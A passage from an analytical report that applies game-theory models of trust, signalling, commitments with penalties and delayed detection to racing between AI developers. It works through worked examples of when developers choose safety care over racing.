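Scholars of war have long studied the same problem. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024), a chapter of the *Handbook of the Economics of Conflict*, analyses two sides that each choose between a peaceful and an aggressive action. A "normal" side has the preferences of a committed type, and a "bad" side always chooses aggression. In the sequential version, the second side sees a signal of the first side's action. The signal always shows an aggressive action correctly, but it shows a peaceful action as aggressive with probability m.

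They set the payoff from mutual peace at 1 and from mutual aggression at 0. A side that is peaceful against an aggressor loses l, and one that is aggressive against a peaceful side gets g. Rescaled in this way, the shared example has l = 1 and g = 1/2. Their cutoffs are for mistrust, the probability that the other side is bad:

simultaneous: 1 / (1 + l/(1 − g)) = 1/3

sequential: 1 / (1 + l/(1 − m(1 + l))) = 1/2 when m = 0.

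These correspond to trust of 2/3 and 1/2, the same thresholds as before, so moving in turn lowers the trust required. The payoff g appears only in the first formula. In the simultaneous game, mutual aggression is an equilibrium however much the sides trust each other. In the sequential game, it is not an equilibrium if the first side's mistrust is below the cutoff, because that side could choose peace and expect a normal rival to do the same.

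The advantage of moving in sequence shrinks as mistakes become more common. If B races whenever A appears to be racing, care is worth 4(1 − m)q to A. With a 10% chance of error, A has to be 56% sure of B. With a 25% chance, A has to be 2/3 sure, as in the simultaneous game (author's calculation from the chapter's formulas). In general, the sequential threshold is lower than the simultaneous one if m is less than g/(1 + l). Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that sequential moves favour peace unless the fear of being misread is large enough.

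Errors also make A's type matter again. Suppose B is 60% sure that A is a normal side, expects a normal side to be peaceful, and knows that a peaceful action looks aggressive 10% of the time. If A's action looks aggressive, B becomes 87% sure that it is and responds with aggression. B would attribute the signal to error and stay peaceful only if it had started out about 95% sure that A was normal (author's arithmetic from the chapter's formula).

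In the chapter, unlike in the shared example, a bad first mover is aggressive even when a peaceful move would give it a higher payoff, so a second mover that sees peace can be certain that the first side is normal. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge that they chose this assumption to simplify the analysis. It matters only in a sequential game, because in a simultaneous game a side with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would be aggressive anyway. If each developer has an independent 60% chance of being committed, and everyone knows this, the chapter's assumption leads to mutual care 36% of the time, because both developers have to be committed. With the shared example's payoffs, mutual care happens 60% of the time, because only the second developer has to be committed (author's arithmetic).

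The treatment that fits an AI developer depends on why it races. A company that only wants a lead over careful rivals has the shared payoffs, and would make a careful first move if it expected rivals to follow. A company that sees no danger, or expects to win a race outright, may prefer mutual racing to mutual care. That preference would lead it to race first even if it were certain that its rival would copy a careful move.

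### When each waits for the other to start

So far the order of moves has been fixed. If either developer can start, each has a reason to wait and see whether the other will. Farrell and Saloner (1985) study this problem in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (*RAND Journal of Economics*), for firms that could move from an old technical standard to a better one. They find that the benefits of sharing a standard cannot trap an industry in the old one if the firms have the same preferences and complete information. But if each firm knows only its own preferences, the industry can get stuck, which they call excess inertia.

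In one model with private preferences, two firms can each switch in either of two periods but cannot switch back. The keenest firms would switch even if they had to do so alone, and the least keen would stay put even if the other firm switched. In equilibrium, a firm's behaviour depends on where its keenness falls relative to two cutoffs. A firm above the upper cutoff switches immediately, a firm between the two waits and switches only if the other has, and a firm below the lower cutoff never switches. Two firms in the middle group will therefore both wait, and neither will switch, even if each would gain from both switching.

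The same reasoning applies to safety with a small change to the shared example. The value of mutual care now varies between developers, with all values from 1 to 5 equally likely, and each developer knows only its own. The other payoffs are still those of a committed type, so racing against a careful rival yields 3. A developer then follows a careful rival if it values mutual care at 3 or more, so half of all developers are committed types.

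A developer that had to go first would have an even chance of being followed, so it would be careful if half its value for mutual care was at least 2. Its cutoff would be 4. If it can wait instead, it may get mutual care without taking the risk, because its rival may start. At the new cutoff c, starting and waiting are worth the same:

c/2 = c(5 − c)/4 + 2(c − 1)/4.

The left side is the value of starting. The right side is the value of waiting, where the rival starts with probability (5 − c)/4 and otherwise both keep racing. The solution is c ≈ 4.56, so 11% of developers start, 39% wait to follow, and half never become careful. Two committed developers keep racing 61% of the time, compared with 50% if one of them had to go first (author's arithmetic). Fudenberg and Koh find that players similarly prefer to stop second when news of a stop arrives late, and they also consider rivals that might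 never stop.

The bandwagon effect in Farrell and Saloner's model is stronger than in an AI race. A firm left alone on an old standard loses the benefit of sharing it, so some firms switch to the new one even though they would have preferred everyone to stay. A developer that keeps racing when its rival is careful gains, getting 3 instead of the 2 it gets when both race. In the example, a quarter of developers value mutual care at between 2 and 3, so they would prefer it to mutual racing but would not follow a rival that started being careful.

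Talk is also less useful in an AI race than in a choice between technical standards. Farrell and Saloner find that firms that both want to switch to a new standard can overcome inertia by telling each other their intentions, although talk can make matters worse when their preferences conflict. A firm that plans to keep the old standard has no reason to persuade its partner to leave it. A racing developer still wants its rival to be careful, so it has a reason to promise care even though it does not plan to be careful itself. Acharya and Ramsay assume that each side has this motive, and give an example in which talk restores cooperation when they drop that assumption.

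### Racing because one cares about safety

The models treat commitment as a fact about a developer's preferences, but a developer's conduct can depend on its rival's for other reasons. Fernández Domingos and Han reproduced the patterns in their experiment with an evolutionary model containing a few conditional strategies. But all participants in the same risk group faced the same rules for winning money, so a player who copied a rival's care did not necessarily have different payoffs from one who exploited it.

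A developer's opinion of its rivals can also make it race. If it believes that it is safer than they are, it may race because it is worried about a catastrophe. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, puts this into a formula. Two players, which Tan mainly takes to be the United States and China, compete to deploy AGI, and the first to do so wins everything. The prize is worth V and costs I to pursue. With probability π the system is safe, and otherwise both players lose D. A player that deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, using its own chance of success. A player whose rival deploys first expects −(1 − π)D, using the rival's. The difference between the two is

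π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. If the players are equally safe, the term is zero and the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy first. If a player believes it is safer, a worse catastrophe gives it more reason to race. Take V = 1, I = 0.1 and D = 9, and suppose a player puts its own chance of a safe system at 90% and its rival's at 80%. Deploying first is then worth 0.8 for the prize, after costs, and another 0.9 for keeping the rival from deploying first. With the same I and D, a perceived safety advantage of more than about 1.1 percentage points would lead the player to deploy even a system worth nothing in itself (author's arithmetic from Tan's formula).

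Tan attributes this reasoning to the heads of three companies. On his account, Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. Altman's remarks, as Tan reports them, fit less well because they are about getting society used to AI and staying ahead of authoritarian states, neither of which requires OpenAI to be better at safety than its rivals. A racing type would also benefit from making any of these arguments publicly, so they are weak evidence of what the companies want.

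In the shared example, such confidence might raise the value of mutual racing to A from 2 to 3, if A thinks that a race is safer with A in it. A would still be a committed type, but it would have to be 75% sure that B will follow before going first with care. If A also thinks that B is unsafe even when careful, racing against a careful B might be worth 4.5 to A instead of 3. That is more than the 4 it gets from mutual care, so A would race even after seeing B take care (author's arithmetic). A would then have the payoffs of a racing type, although its motive is to prevent a catastrophe.

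A first mover therefore has to estimate both whether its rival wants mutual care and whether the rival will accept its safety measures as adequate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even people who are trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. Suppose there is a 70% chance that B wants mutual care and, if it does, a 70% chance that it accepts A's safety measures. The chance that B follows is then 49% (author's arithmetic), which is just too low for A to go first.

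Tan himself raises the unilateralist's curse as an objection to acting on the premium. When several parties can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic one is likely to act, and may well be mistaken. Two developers can each believe that they are the safer one, but at most one is right. Both then have a reason to hurry, which raises the overall risk.

Another objection follows from Tan's assumption that safety depends on the time spent on research. He sets the chance of a safe system at 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the research time and λ is the rate of learning. With λ = 0.5 a year, a developer that plans to take four years would reach 86%, and a rival that takes three would reach 78%. To deploy six months before that rival, the first developer would have to stop research after two and a half years, when its chance would be only 71% (author's arithmetic). Being more patient therefore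 gives a developer no advantage if it has to deploy first, unless it also learns faster. Tan's basic model assumes equal learning rates, and he leaves to companion work the case where players choose how much to invest in safety.

The formula also leaves out mutual restraint. It compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy, because Tan assumes that the race has already begun and that the rival will keep going. He contrasts this with the RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players can still choose to cooperate. If the rival would follow a careful move, racing creates part of the danger that the premium is supposed to avert. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and trades some safety for speed. Both effects reduce the value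 of deploying first, even for a developer that really is safer.

A fear of losing is also easy to mistake for a fear of unsafe AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare an AI race to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Tan's formula suggests a way to tell the two motives apart, because the premium becomes negative when the rival is safer. If the developer in the earlier example instead puts its own chances at 80% and its rival's at 90%, deploying first is worth 0.2 less than letting the rival do so (author's arithmetic). A developer mainly concerned with safety would then let its rival go first, while one that mainly feared losing would still race.

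## Which safety measures are credible signals of commitment

If A can still revise its choice after B's is final, B will be careful only if it is at least 50% sure that A is committed. If B is only 30% sure, both developers race, even if each would have stayed careful as long as the other did.

A could change B's mind by taking a safety measure that a racing type would not take, or one that would stop a racing type from switching later. Spending a lot of money on safety seems like an obvious example of the first kind.

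### Why expense alone proves nothing

Suppose that before B chooses, A pays a cost k that it cannot recover (a sunk cost) for a visible safety measure. If the payment persuades B to be careful, a committed A ends up with 4 − k, and a racing A, which will switch to racing once B has chosen, ends up with 5 − k. If A pays nothing, B races and A gets 2. A committed A will therefore pay up to 2 to persuade B, and a racing A will pay up to 3.

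A cost must exceed 3 to deter the racing type, but the committed type would not pay more than 2. Below 2, both types would pay, so B learns nothing from the payment. Between 2 and 3, only a racing type could gain by paying, so a payment would count against the company that made it (author's arithmetic).

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, prove the same result for states. They ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage from AI to threaten their survival. In their model, an adversary that is not reassured starts a preventive war, in which the United States loses c. A restrained United States gains nothing from exploiting its advantage, while an aggressive one gains V. To avoid the war, the restrained type would accept a sunk cost of up to c, and the aggressive type up to c + V. The shared example has the same structure,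 with c = 2 and V = 1. The difference between the two limits is V, the aggressive type's gain from betrayal, so sunk costs are least effective as signals when that gain is largest.

There is an exception when a measure lowers a racing type's payoff more than a committed type's. If it lowers the racing type's payoff by at least 3 and the committed type's by no more than 2, only the committed type adopts it. Safety research might meet this condition if committed developers value the results for their own sake and racing developers do not. But Patell and Guest point out that both companies and governments already want AI systems that follow their specifications. Research on making systems do this signals commitment only to the extent that it exceeds what a company would have done anyway, and a rival can only guess at that amount.

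### Starting with smaller stakes

The central result of *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd applied this result to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the model that they later tested. Each of two players knows whether it is committed or racing, and believes the other is committed with the same probability t. They play two rounds, choosing simultaneously in each. The payoffs in the first round are α times those in the second, so a low α means starting with low stakes. After the first round, each player sees what the other did and revises how much it trusts the other. A player who takes care in the first round loses little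 if the other is also careful, but loses a lot if the other races.

Suppose committed types open with care and racing types open by racing, so that the first round reveals everyone's type. With the payoffs of the shared example, a committed player that opens with care can expect to gain 2t in the second round, because with probability t it gets 4 instead of 2. In the first round it expects 4t from care and t + 2 from racing, both multiplied by α, so it gives up α(2 − 3t). It is willing to open with care if

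α ≤ 2t / (2 − 3t).

A racing player that opened with care to deceive the other would gain 3t in the second round, because with probability t it would get 5 instead of 2. It would give up α(2 − t) in the first round. It prefers to race from the start if

α ≥ 3t / (2 − t).

When trust is 40%, both conditions hold if the first round's stakes are between 0.75 and 1 times the second's. Two committed developers can then identify each other and be careful in both rounds, although they would need trust of 2/3 to be careful in a single round. If the first round's stakes were smaller, racing types would pretend to be committed, and if they were larger, committed types would not risk being careful in the first round. At 30% trust, the range narrows to between 0.53 and 0.55. Below 2/7, or about 29%, no stakes satisfy both conditions, because a racing type would take a bigger risk to win trust than a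 committed type would (author's arithmetic).

Yoder and Haynes quote a stronger claim from Kydd's 2005 book, that cooperation is possible between well-meaning states however little they trust each other at first. This follows from the payoffs in the version they describe. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 to a committed type and 1 to a racing type, while exploiting the other player is worth 1 to a committed type and 2 to a racing type. Both types get 0 from mutual defection and −1 from being exploited. Winning the other's cooperation in the second round is therefore worth 2 to both types. When trust, t, is below 50%, the window runs from 2t to 2t/(1 − 2t), so it narrows as trust falls but never closes. At 10% trust it runs from 0.20 to 0.25 (author's arithmetic).

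In the shared example, the racing type has more to gain from being trusted, enough to close the window when trust is low. If a racing type gained 8 instead of 5 from exploiting a careful rival, the window would close at 36% trust. Even an unlimited prize would not push that point above 40%, because a bigger prize also makes racing in the first round more tempting (author's arithmetic). This limit depends on the prize being available in both rounds. If a racing developer could win a lasting lead only in the second round, it would have more reason to behave well in the first.

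Other outcomes are possible outside the window. When trust is already high and the first-round stakes are low, both types act with care in the first round, and the racing types defect in the second. When trust and stakes are both low, racing types sometimes pretend to be committed, and committed types sometimes respond with care. An equilibrium in which everyone races in both rounds also always exists. Kydd, and later Yoder and Haynes, set it aside as unrealistic for players who trust each other enough to do better, but it may be harder to dismiss for two AI companies that are already racing.

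For AI developers, the first round might be a short delay to one product, and the second a halt to training the next generation of systems. The model implies that the delay should be a big enough sacrifice to deter a developer that prefers to race, so holding back a product with few likely customers would not reassure other developers.

### The model in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, at Purdue University. In each game, a computer paired two players at random, gave each a type, and told each player their own type and the chance that the other was committed, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. The stakes in the first round were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2 times those in the second.

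In the second round, a committed player earned $1 for mutual cooperation, $0.67 for exploiting the other player, $0.33 for mutual defection and nothing for being exploited. A racing player earned $1 for exploiting the other player and $0.67 for mutual cooperation, with the other two amounts unchanged. Between the rounds, players guessed the other's type, earning $0.50 if they were right, and said how confident they were. The 18 sessions, each with 24 to 43 games, produced 8,046 observations.

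As Kydd's theory predicts, cooperating in the first round was a stronger signal of commitment when the stakes were higher. Both types cooperated less in that round as the stakes rose, but racing players stopped cooperating at lower stakes than committed players did. The share of cooperators who were committed types rose from less than 60% at the lowest stakes to nearly 85% at the highest. Players also raised their trust more after seeing cooperation at higher stakes. As a result, pairs of committed players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first round's stakes had been intermediate.

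But the effect was much smaller than predicted. In theory, pairs of committed players should always cooperate in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. Averaged over the three levels of trust, their actual rate of mutual cooperation peaked at just over 40%, when the stakes were 0.6. At the highest level of trust it peaked at 54%, although in theory committed players at that level should cooperate without learning anything from the first round. At the lowest level, 60% to 80% of committed pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes.

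Yoder and Haynes found that committed players defected in the first round 43.4% of the time in conditions where cooperating would have been their best choice, given how people actually played. They often did so at a considerable cost. With high trust and stakes of 0.6, for instance, cooperating in the first round earned an average of $0.91 over the game, while defecting earned $0.65.

Yoder and Haynes attribute much of this to excessive pessimism. Under conditions that favoured cooperation, committed players who had defected raised their trust by 0.189 after seeing the other player cooperate, compared with 0.254 for those who had cooperated. The defectors also guessed the other player's type correctly only 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that risk aversion may explain some of the defections, but it would not explain the worse guesses. Because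 the players chose whether to cooperate, the comparison does not establish that pessimism caused the defections.

Company executives might do better than students, because they have more time, more advice and more at stake. But the students knew the exact chance that the other player was committed, knew both types' payoffs and saw every first-round move without error. AI developers have none of these advantages. The experiment therefore supports starting small, but a developer that relied on Kydd's equilibrium would probably overestimate its chance of being understood.

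### Promises with penalties

A can also reassure B without revealing its type. Suppose A publicly promises to be careful and would face a penalty f, such as a fine, a lawsuit or a loss of reputation, only if it races. Political scientists call this tying hands. B makes its final choice after hearing the promise, and A then decides whether to keep it.

If B is careful, a racing A gets 4 by keeping its promise and 5 − f by breaking it, where f is the penalty, so any penalty above 1 makes it keep the promise. Patell and Guest derive the same condition: the penalty must be at least as large as the gain from betrayal. Both types of A would make the promise, since it raises their payoff from 2 to 4. B therefore learns nothing about A's preferences, but no longer needs to, because either type will be careful.

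The penalty also matters if B races. If the penalty f applies whenever A races, A gets 2 − f by racing in reply and nothing by staying careful. With a penalty between 1 and 2, A still races in reply. B can foresee this, so even a B of the racing type is careful, because it then gets 4 rather than 2. A penalty above 2 exposes A, because A would then stay careful whatever B did. A committed B would still be careful, but a B of the racing type would race and get 5, leaving A with nothing (author's arithmetic).

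The safe range between 1 and 2 depends on knowing how much A would gain from betrayal. Suppose B thinks A might get 7, not 5, by racing against a careful rival. Only a penalty above 3 would then reassure B, and any unconditional penalty that large would also stop A from responding if B raced.

A release clause, under which A owes nothing if B races first, lets the penalty be as large as B wants without stopping A from responding. A penalty of 2 that applies only to racing against a careful rival reduces a racing type's payoff there from 5 to 3, which gives it the same payoffs as a committed type. The clause also means A risks nothing by promising, even if B is a rival that would race knowing that A would copy it. Without the clause, a penalty of 1.5 would leave A with only 0.5 against such a rival, so A would have to be at least 43% sure that B was not that type before promising (author's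 arithmetic).

The drawback is that someone has to decide whether B raced. Suppose the judge wrongly excuses A a quarter of the time when B has been careful. The expected penalty for betrayal is then 0.75f, so f has to be above 1.33. If the judge also wrongly punishes A a quarter of the time when B has raced, A will still respond to racing as long as f is below 8. The range from 1.33 to 8 is wide, so the judge doesn't have to be very accurate. The judge's independence matters more, because if A is the judge, it can excuse itself every time, and then no penalty is large enough to deter betrayal (author's arithmetic).

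A promise is also weaker than it looks if it has a clause that releases A when any rival races. If A makes such a promise to three rivals, each independently careful 80% of the time, at least one of them will race and the promise will lapse 49% of the time (author's arithmetic). It would lapse even towards any rivals that had been careful.

Release clauses remove a developer's incentive to race against a careful rival, but it may still race for fear that its rival will. If two developers each promise to be careful unless the other races, and both race, neither has broken its promise. Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium when they choose simultaneously. Larger penalties make it easier for them to choose care instead. If two racing types each face a penalty of 5 for racing against a careful rival, each needs to be only 1/3 sure that the other will be careful (author's arithmetic).

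### Voluntary commitments in an evolving population

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied conditional promises in a population of developers that copy the strategies that earn the most. The developers race in pairs under rules much like those of Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. Safe development moves at speed 1, and unsafe development moves at 1.5 in most of the examples.

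At those speeds, if an unsafe winner's risk of losing everything is below about 33%, unsafe development gives the developers a higher combined payoff, and it also spreads. Above about 78%, safe development gives the higher combined payoff and spreads. In between, developers would do better if all were safe, but unsafe development spreads. Most of this middle range is a prisoner's dilemma. From a risk of about 67% upwards, it is an assurance game, but unsafe development still spreads until the risk reaches 78% because a developer loses so much by being safe against an unsafe rival (author's arithmetic from the paper's formulas).

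Han and colleagues then let two developers commit to safety before they race. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. Some developers refuse and race openly, which carries no penalty, while others agree and then cheat. The most important strategy in the results is to agree, then act safely if the other developer also agrees, race if it refuses, and punish it if it cheats. Racing when the other developer refuses works like a release clause, except that it depends on whether the rival commits, not on what the rival does later.

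In the lower part of the middle range, this strategy became the most common. Developers that raced openly gained no advantage over those using it, because those developers raced against them too. Commitments reduced unsafe development most clearly where punishment alone had worked badly. At low risk, open racing prevailed, whereas severe punishment of all unsafe development would have suppressed it if punishing did little harm to the punisher. Han and colleagues count allowing this racing as an advantage because their measure of welfare includes only the developers' own payoffs. If accidents also hurt the public, some of the racing that their scheme permits would be undesirable.

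The results depended on how much punishing a cheat slowed the safe developer. In the main examples, punishment reduces a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. When punishing slows the safe developer by only 0.3, it continues at 0.7 and stays ahead of the cheat. When punishing slows it by 1, it stops (author's arithmetic), and some cheats survived in the population. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing without slowing the safe developer. In both versions, the punisher reliably finds out who has cheated, so the model leaves out the problem of finding an independent judge.

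### Sorting safety measures by their costs

Patell and Guest use four categories of costly signal from the political scientist Kai Quek. A sender bears a sunk cost immediately and an instalment cost later, whatever it does. It bears a tied-hands cost only if it breaks its word. It bears a reducible cost immediately, but can recover some of it later by acting in a particular way. Quek's example of a reducible cost is a bomb shelter, which offsets part of its cost if the state that built it goes to war. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also draws on these categories to advise governments on signals about AI.

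Most safety measures combine several kinds of cost. Applied to an AI developer, the definitions give roughly the following.

| Measure | Costs the developer pays in any case | Costs that depend on its later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Staff time to write it (sunk) | Loss of reputation, or legal liability, if it breaks the framework (tied hands) |
| Outside evaluators | Fees and staff time for each round of tests (instalment) | Bad publicity if the evaluators can report a breach (tied hands) |
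| Delayed release | Sales already lost (sunk) and further sales lost each month (instalment) | None, unless it has promised to keep waiting (tied hands) |
| Safety spending | Money already spent (sunk) and continuing salaries (instalment) | Part of the money back, if the work makes later care cheaper (reducible) |
| Legal structure | Legal fees and lost investors (sunk) | Lawsuits or dismissals, if someone can enforce the rules (tied hands) |

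Outsiders can most easily put a figure on the middle column, but it does least to distinguish a committed developer from a racing one. An instalment cost has the same weakness as a sunk cost, because a racing developer that expects to profit from its rival's trust will bear that too. CSET describes credible signals as pledges or actions that the sender cannot back out of without losing politically, reputationally or financially. By that standard, a measure's credibility depends on the right-hand column.

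A company could face heavy penalties for breaking a published framework if customers, courts or employees held it to its word. If it can first rewrite the framework without consequences, the penalty is close to zero. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that statements of ethical commitment cannot by themselves signal ethical intent. They would have to reliably accompany ethical behaviour, and a company can publish principles without changing what it does. Signals that require more sacrifice are harder to fake, but she warns that they may be incompatible with competitive success, and a developer that goes out of business can no longer reassure others.

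Outside evaluators can make breaking a promise riskier by making it more likely that others find out. But evaluators inside A can't see what B is doing, so they may not be able to judge whether a release clause applies. Whoever judges that would need access to both companies. CSET notes that costly signals create tensions between transparency, privacy and security, and rivals would be especially wary of letting the same outsider into both laboratories.

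Unlike with a simple payment, how much a company loses by delaying a release depends on what its rival does. The company may lose little if the rival also waits, but it may lose customers for good if the rival releases its own product. A delay therefore resembles first-round care in Kydd's model, and it can separate committed types from racing types when the stakes are right. But companies also delay products for other reasons, such as chip shortages or disappointing performance. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, identifies a similar problem between states, which often cannot tell why another state cooperated.

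Low safety spending is not good evidence that a company is a racing type. Yoder observes that a well-meaning state may contribute little to a shared good, such as an open trading system, if a stronger state will provide it anyway. A committed AI developer might likewise spend little on safety research if its rivals publish theirs for everyone.

Spending can become a reducible cost if the results are useful only to a careful developer. Suppose a company pays 3 for testing equipment and recovers 1.5 if it stays careful, because the equipment makes its later tests cheaper. Against a careful rival, even a racing type would then stay careful, because it would get 2.5 by doing so and only 2 by racing. The refund has the same effect as a penalty of 1.5 for racing, and it works because it is greater than the 1 that the racing type would otherwise gain by racing (author's arithmetic).

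Patell and Guest propose escrow as a more deliberate version. A third party holds something valuable and keeps it if the sender breaks its promise. For example, a state could place AI chips in another country and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them. In their model, the state also loses its deposit if its rival attacks despite the state's promise. A contract between companies could instead return the deposit when a rival races, but that again requires an independent judge.

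A legal structure, such as a charter that puts safety before profit, constrains a company only if somebody is willing and able to enforce it. If the managers choose the people who would enforce the charter, they are close to policing themselves. Patell and Guest also discuss foreclosure guarantees, which make betrayal very difficult or impossible instead of just penalizing it. For example, an AI developer might give up the computing power it would need to race. Its rivals would have to verify that it had no other source, and it could not respond if they raced, so the guarantee would have the same drawback as a penalty above 2.

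### Who punishes a broken promise of restraint

Most of the tied-hands costs in the table depend on an audience that would punish a broken promise. Yoder argues that such audiences are more dependable for threats than for promises of restraint, because a leader who backs down from a threat of war looks weak to voters at home, while one who breaks a promise of restraint to take advantage of an adversary may look strong. The evidence is divided. Yoder cites experiments in which audience costs for assurances were absent or weaker than for threats, but Patell and Guest cite Takei (2025), who concluded from a survey experiment that audience costs can make assurances credible.

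A rival assessing an AI company's safety promise has to consider who would object if the company broke it, and whether the company could do without them. Investors may forgive a broken promise that increases profits, and customers may welcome the product that the company had promised to hold back. Employees who joined because of the promise, and regulators who relied on it, have more reason to object.

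Yoder also argues that promises of restraint usually have drawbacks even for those who mean to keep them. A state that disarms to reassure one rival is weaker against all the others. Likewise, if developer A pauses to reassure B, C gains time to catch up, and a clause that releases A only if B races does not protect A against C. A committed developer may therefore refuse a promise that it would accept in a simple two-player model, and its refusal would look the same as a racing type's.

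### When power or preferences change

Patell and Guest identify two further problems, power shift and type shift. They write about states, in an extreme case where one state might become able to dominate all the others. The problems should be milder for companies, which compete for smaller prizes and remain subject to courts and governments.

The power-shift problem is that a promise made today must still hold when the sender is much stronger. A penalty of 1.5 is enough while racing against a careful rival has a payoff of 5. If technical progress raises that payoff to 10 and leaves the others unchanged, the penalty has to be above 6 (author's arithmetic). A fine that looks enormous to a company now may be trivial once it has a large lead, and customers who have no alternative cannot punish it by leaving. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could increase the amount in escrow as its economy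 grows. A company could similarly set its penalty as a share of future revenue.

Changes in power also affect what a rival can infer from care today. Yoder argues that a rising state with hostile aims has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, because revealing those aims would provoke others to hold it back. He cites China's cooperation with American-led institutions in the early 2000s. Some observers thought even a hostile China would have cooperated in this way. For the same reason, if an AI company takes care while it trails its rivals and expects to overtake them, this is weak evidence of commitment to safety. Care by a company at the height of its lead is stronger evidence, because the company is passing up the best opportunity it is likely to have to exploit that lead.

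The type-shift problem is that a signaller's preferences can change after it signals. Patell and Guest suppose that a restrained state becomes aggressive with probability p before it gains its advantage. Its adversary holds back only if p is no more than c/L, where c is now the adversary's own loss from preventive war and L is its loss if the state turns on it. In the shared example, B loses 2 if both race and 4 if A exploits it, so the limit on p is 1/2. If B is 80% sure that A is committed today but thinks a committed company has a 40% chance of changing, it is only 48% sure that A will be committed later, so it races. Even if B is certain of A today, a 10% chance of change each year would bring its confidence below 50% in the seventh year (author's arithmetic).

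A new chief executive, a stock market listing or a change of owner could alter a company's type. Change can also be for the better, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms become committed as the risk of disaster grows.

Patell and Guest's formula assumes that a state that turns aggressive will break its promise, but it will do so only if the penalty is too small to deter its new leaders. A penalty large enough to deter any racing type works whoever is in charge, as long as the new leaders cannot cancel it. Appointing people with a record of restraint, which Patell and Guest also consider, offers no such protection once those people leave. An enforceable contract is therefore a better signal than the founders' sincerity for a company whose leadership may change, even if its rivals are sure the founders are sincere.

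## When safety conduct is observed late

A contract or a pause reassures a rival only once the rival knows about it. The detection lag is the time between when a developer changes its conduct and when its rival learns of the change. In the report so far, this lag has been zero, because the second mover has seen everything immediately.

To see what a lag does in the shared example, let the payoffs build up evenly over a year. A is careful from the start and cannot turn back. B is a committed type, but it races until it hears what A has done. If the news takes a fraction d of the year, A gets nothing during that time and earns at the rate of 4 afterwards, which makes 4(1 − d). If A races as well, it gets 2. So even if A is certain of B, going first pays only if the news takes less than six months. If A's trust in B is q, it needs

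4q(1 − d) ≥ 2.

With no lag, this is 50%, as before. With a three-month lag it is 67%, the same as when the two developers chose simultaneously, so moving in sequence no longer has an advantage (author's arithmetic).

### Racing on, stopping first and waiting for news

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model a race between two firms that can each stop permanently, and add a random lag before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. The news arrives at a constant rate ω, so the mean lag is 1/ω. It is never false, but it doesn't include the date of the stop. A firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still developing or has already stopped.

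The simplest version starts at the point where each firm would stop if the other did. A firm's own work raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's work lowers them at rate β. Disaster arrives at a constant rate λ while either firm is developing, and firms discount the future at rate r. Since λ is greater than α, a firm will stop as soon as it learns that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25.

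A stream of profit that starts at 1 and loses value at a total rate k is worth 1/k, which gives each course of play a value per unit of current profit. The last column uses a news rate of 0.5, which means an average lag of 2 (author's arithmetic from the paper's formulas).

| Course of play | Value | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 1/r | 10 |
| Both race for ever (R) | 1/(r + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
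| Stop beside a rival that never stops (U) | 1/(r + λ + β) | 0.74 |
| Stop first, and the rival stops when it hears (F) | (1 + ω/r)/(r + λ + β + ω) | 3.24 |
| Race beside a rival that has already stopped, until the news comes (W) | (1 + ω/r)/(r + λ − α + ω) | 5.45 |

In the last two rows, the firm earns its current profit and has a chance, at rate ω, of moving up to the safe value of 1/r. In the meantime, profits fall at rate β in the row for a firm that stopped first, and rise at rate α in the row for a firm still racing after its rival has stopped.

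Now suppose that the rival will race until it hears of a stop. Stopping first is as good as racing for ever when F equals R, which means

(1 + ω/r)(r + λ − α + β) = r + λ + β + ω.

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves

ω̄ = rα/(λ − α + β).

With the illustrative values, ω̄ is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15. If news arrives at a lower rate than this, neither firm ever gains by stopping first, and it is an equilibrium for both to race until disaster. When news is instant, no equilibrium goes past the ceiling. A long enough delay can therefore make disaster certain even though both firms would rather stop.

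The critical rate is higher when firms gain more from their own work or are more impatient. It is lower when the technology is more dangerous or when rivals do each other more damage. Danger and damage hurt racing firms for as long as the race lasts, but they hurt a firm that stops first only until the news arrives.

A rate of 1/15 is a very weak requirement, since it allows a mean lag of 15 time units when disaster arrives after one unit on average. At this rate, a firm that stops has only one chance in 16 that its rival learns of the stop before disaster strikes. It is still willing to stop, because mutual safety is worth 10 and the race is worth only 1.18. Firms answer a stop only if the hazard is above 0.5, and even just above that level the critical lag would be about 5 units (author's arithmetic). In this example, lateness alone does little harm between two firms that are sure of each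 other's preferences.

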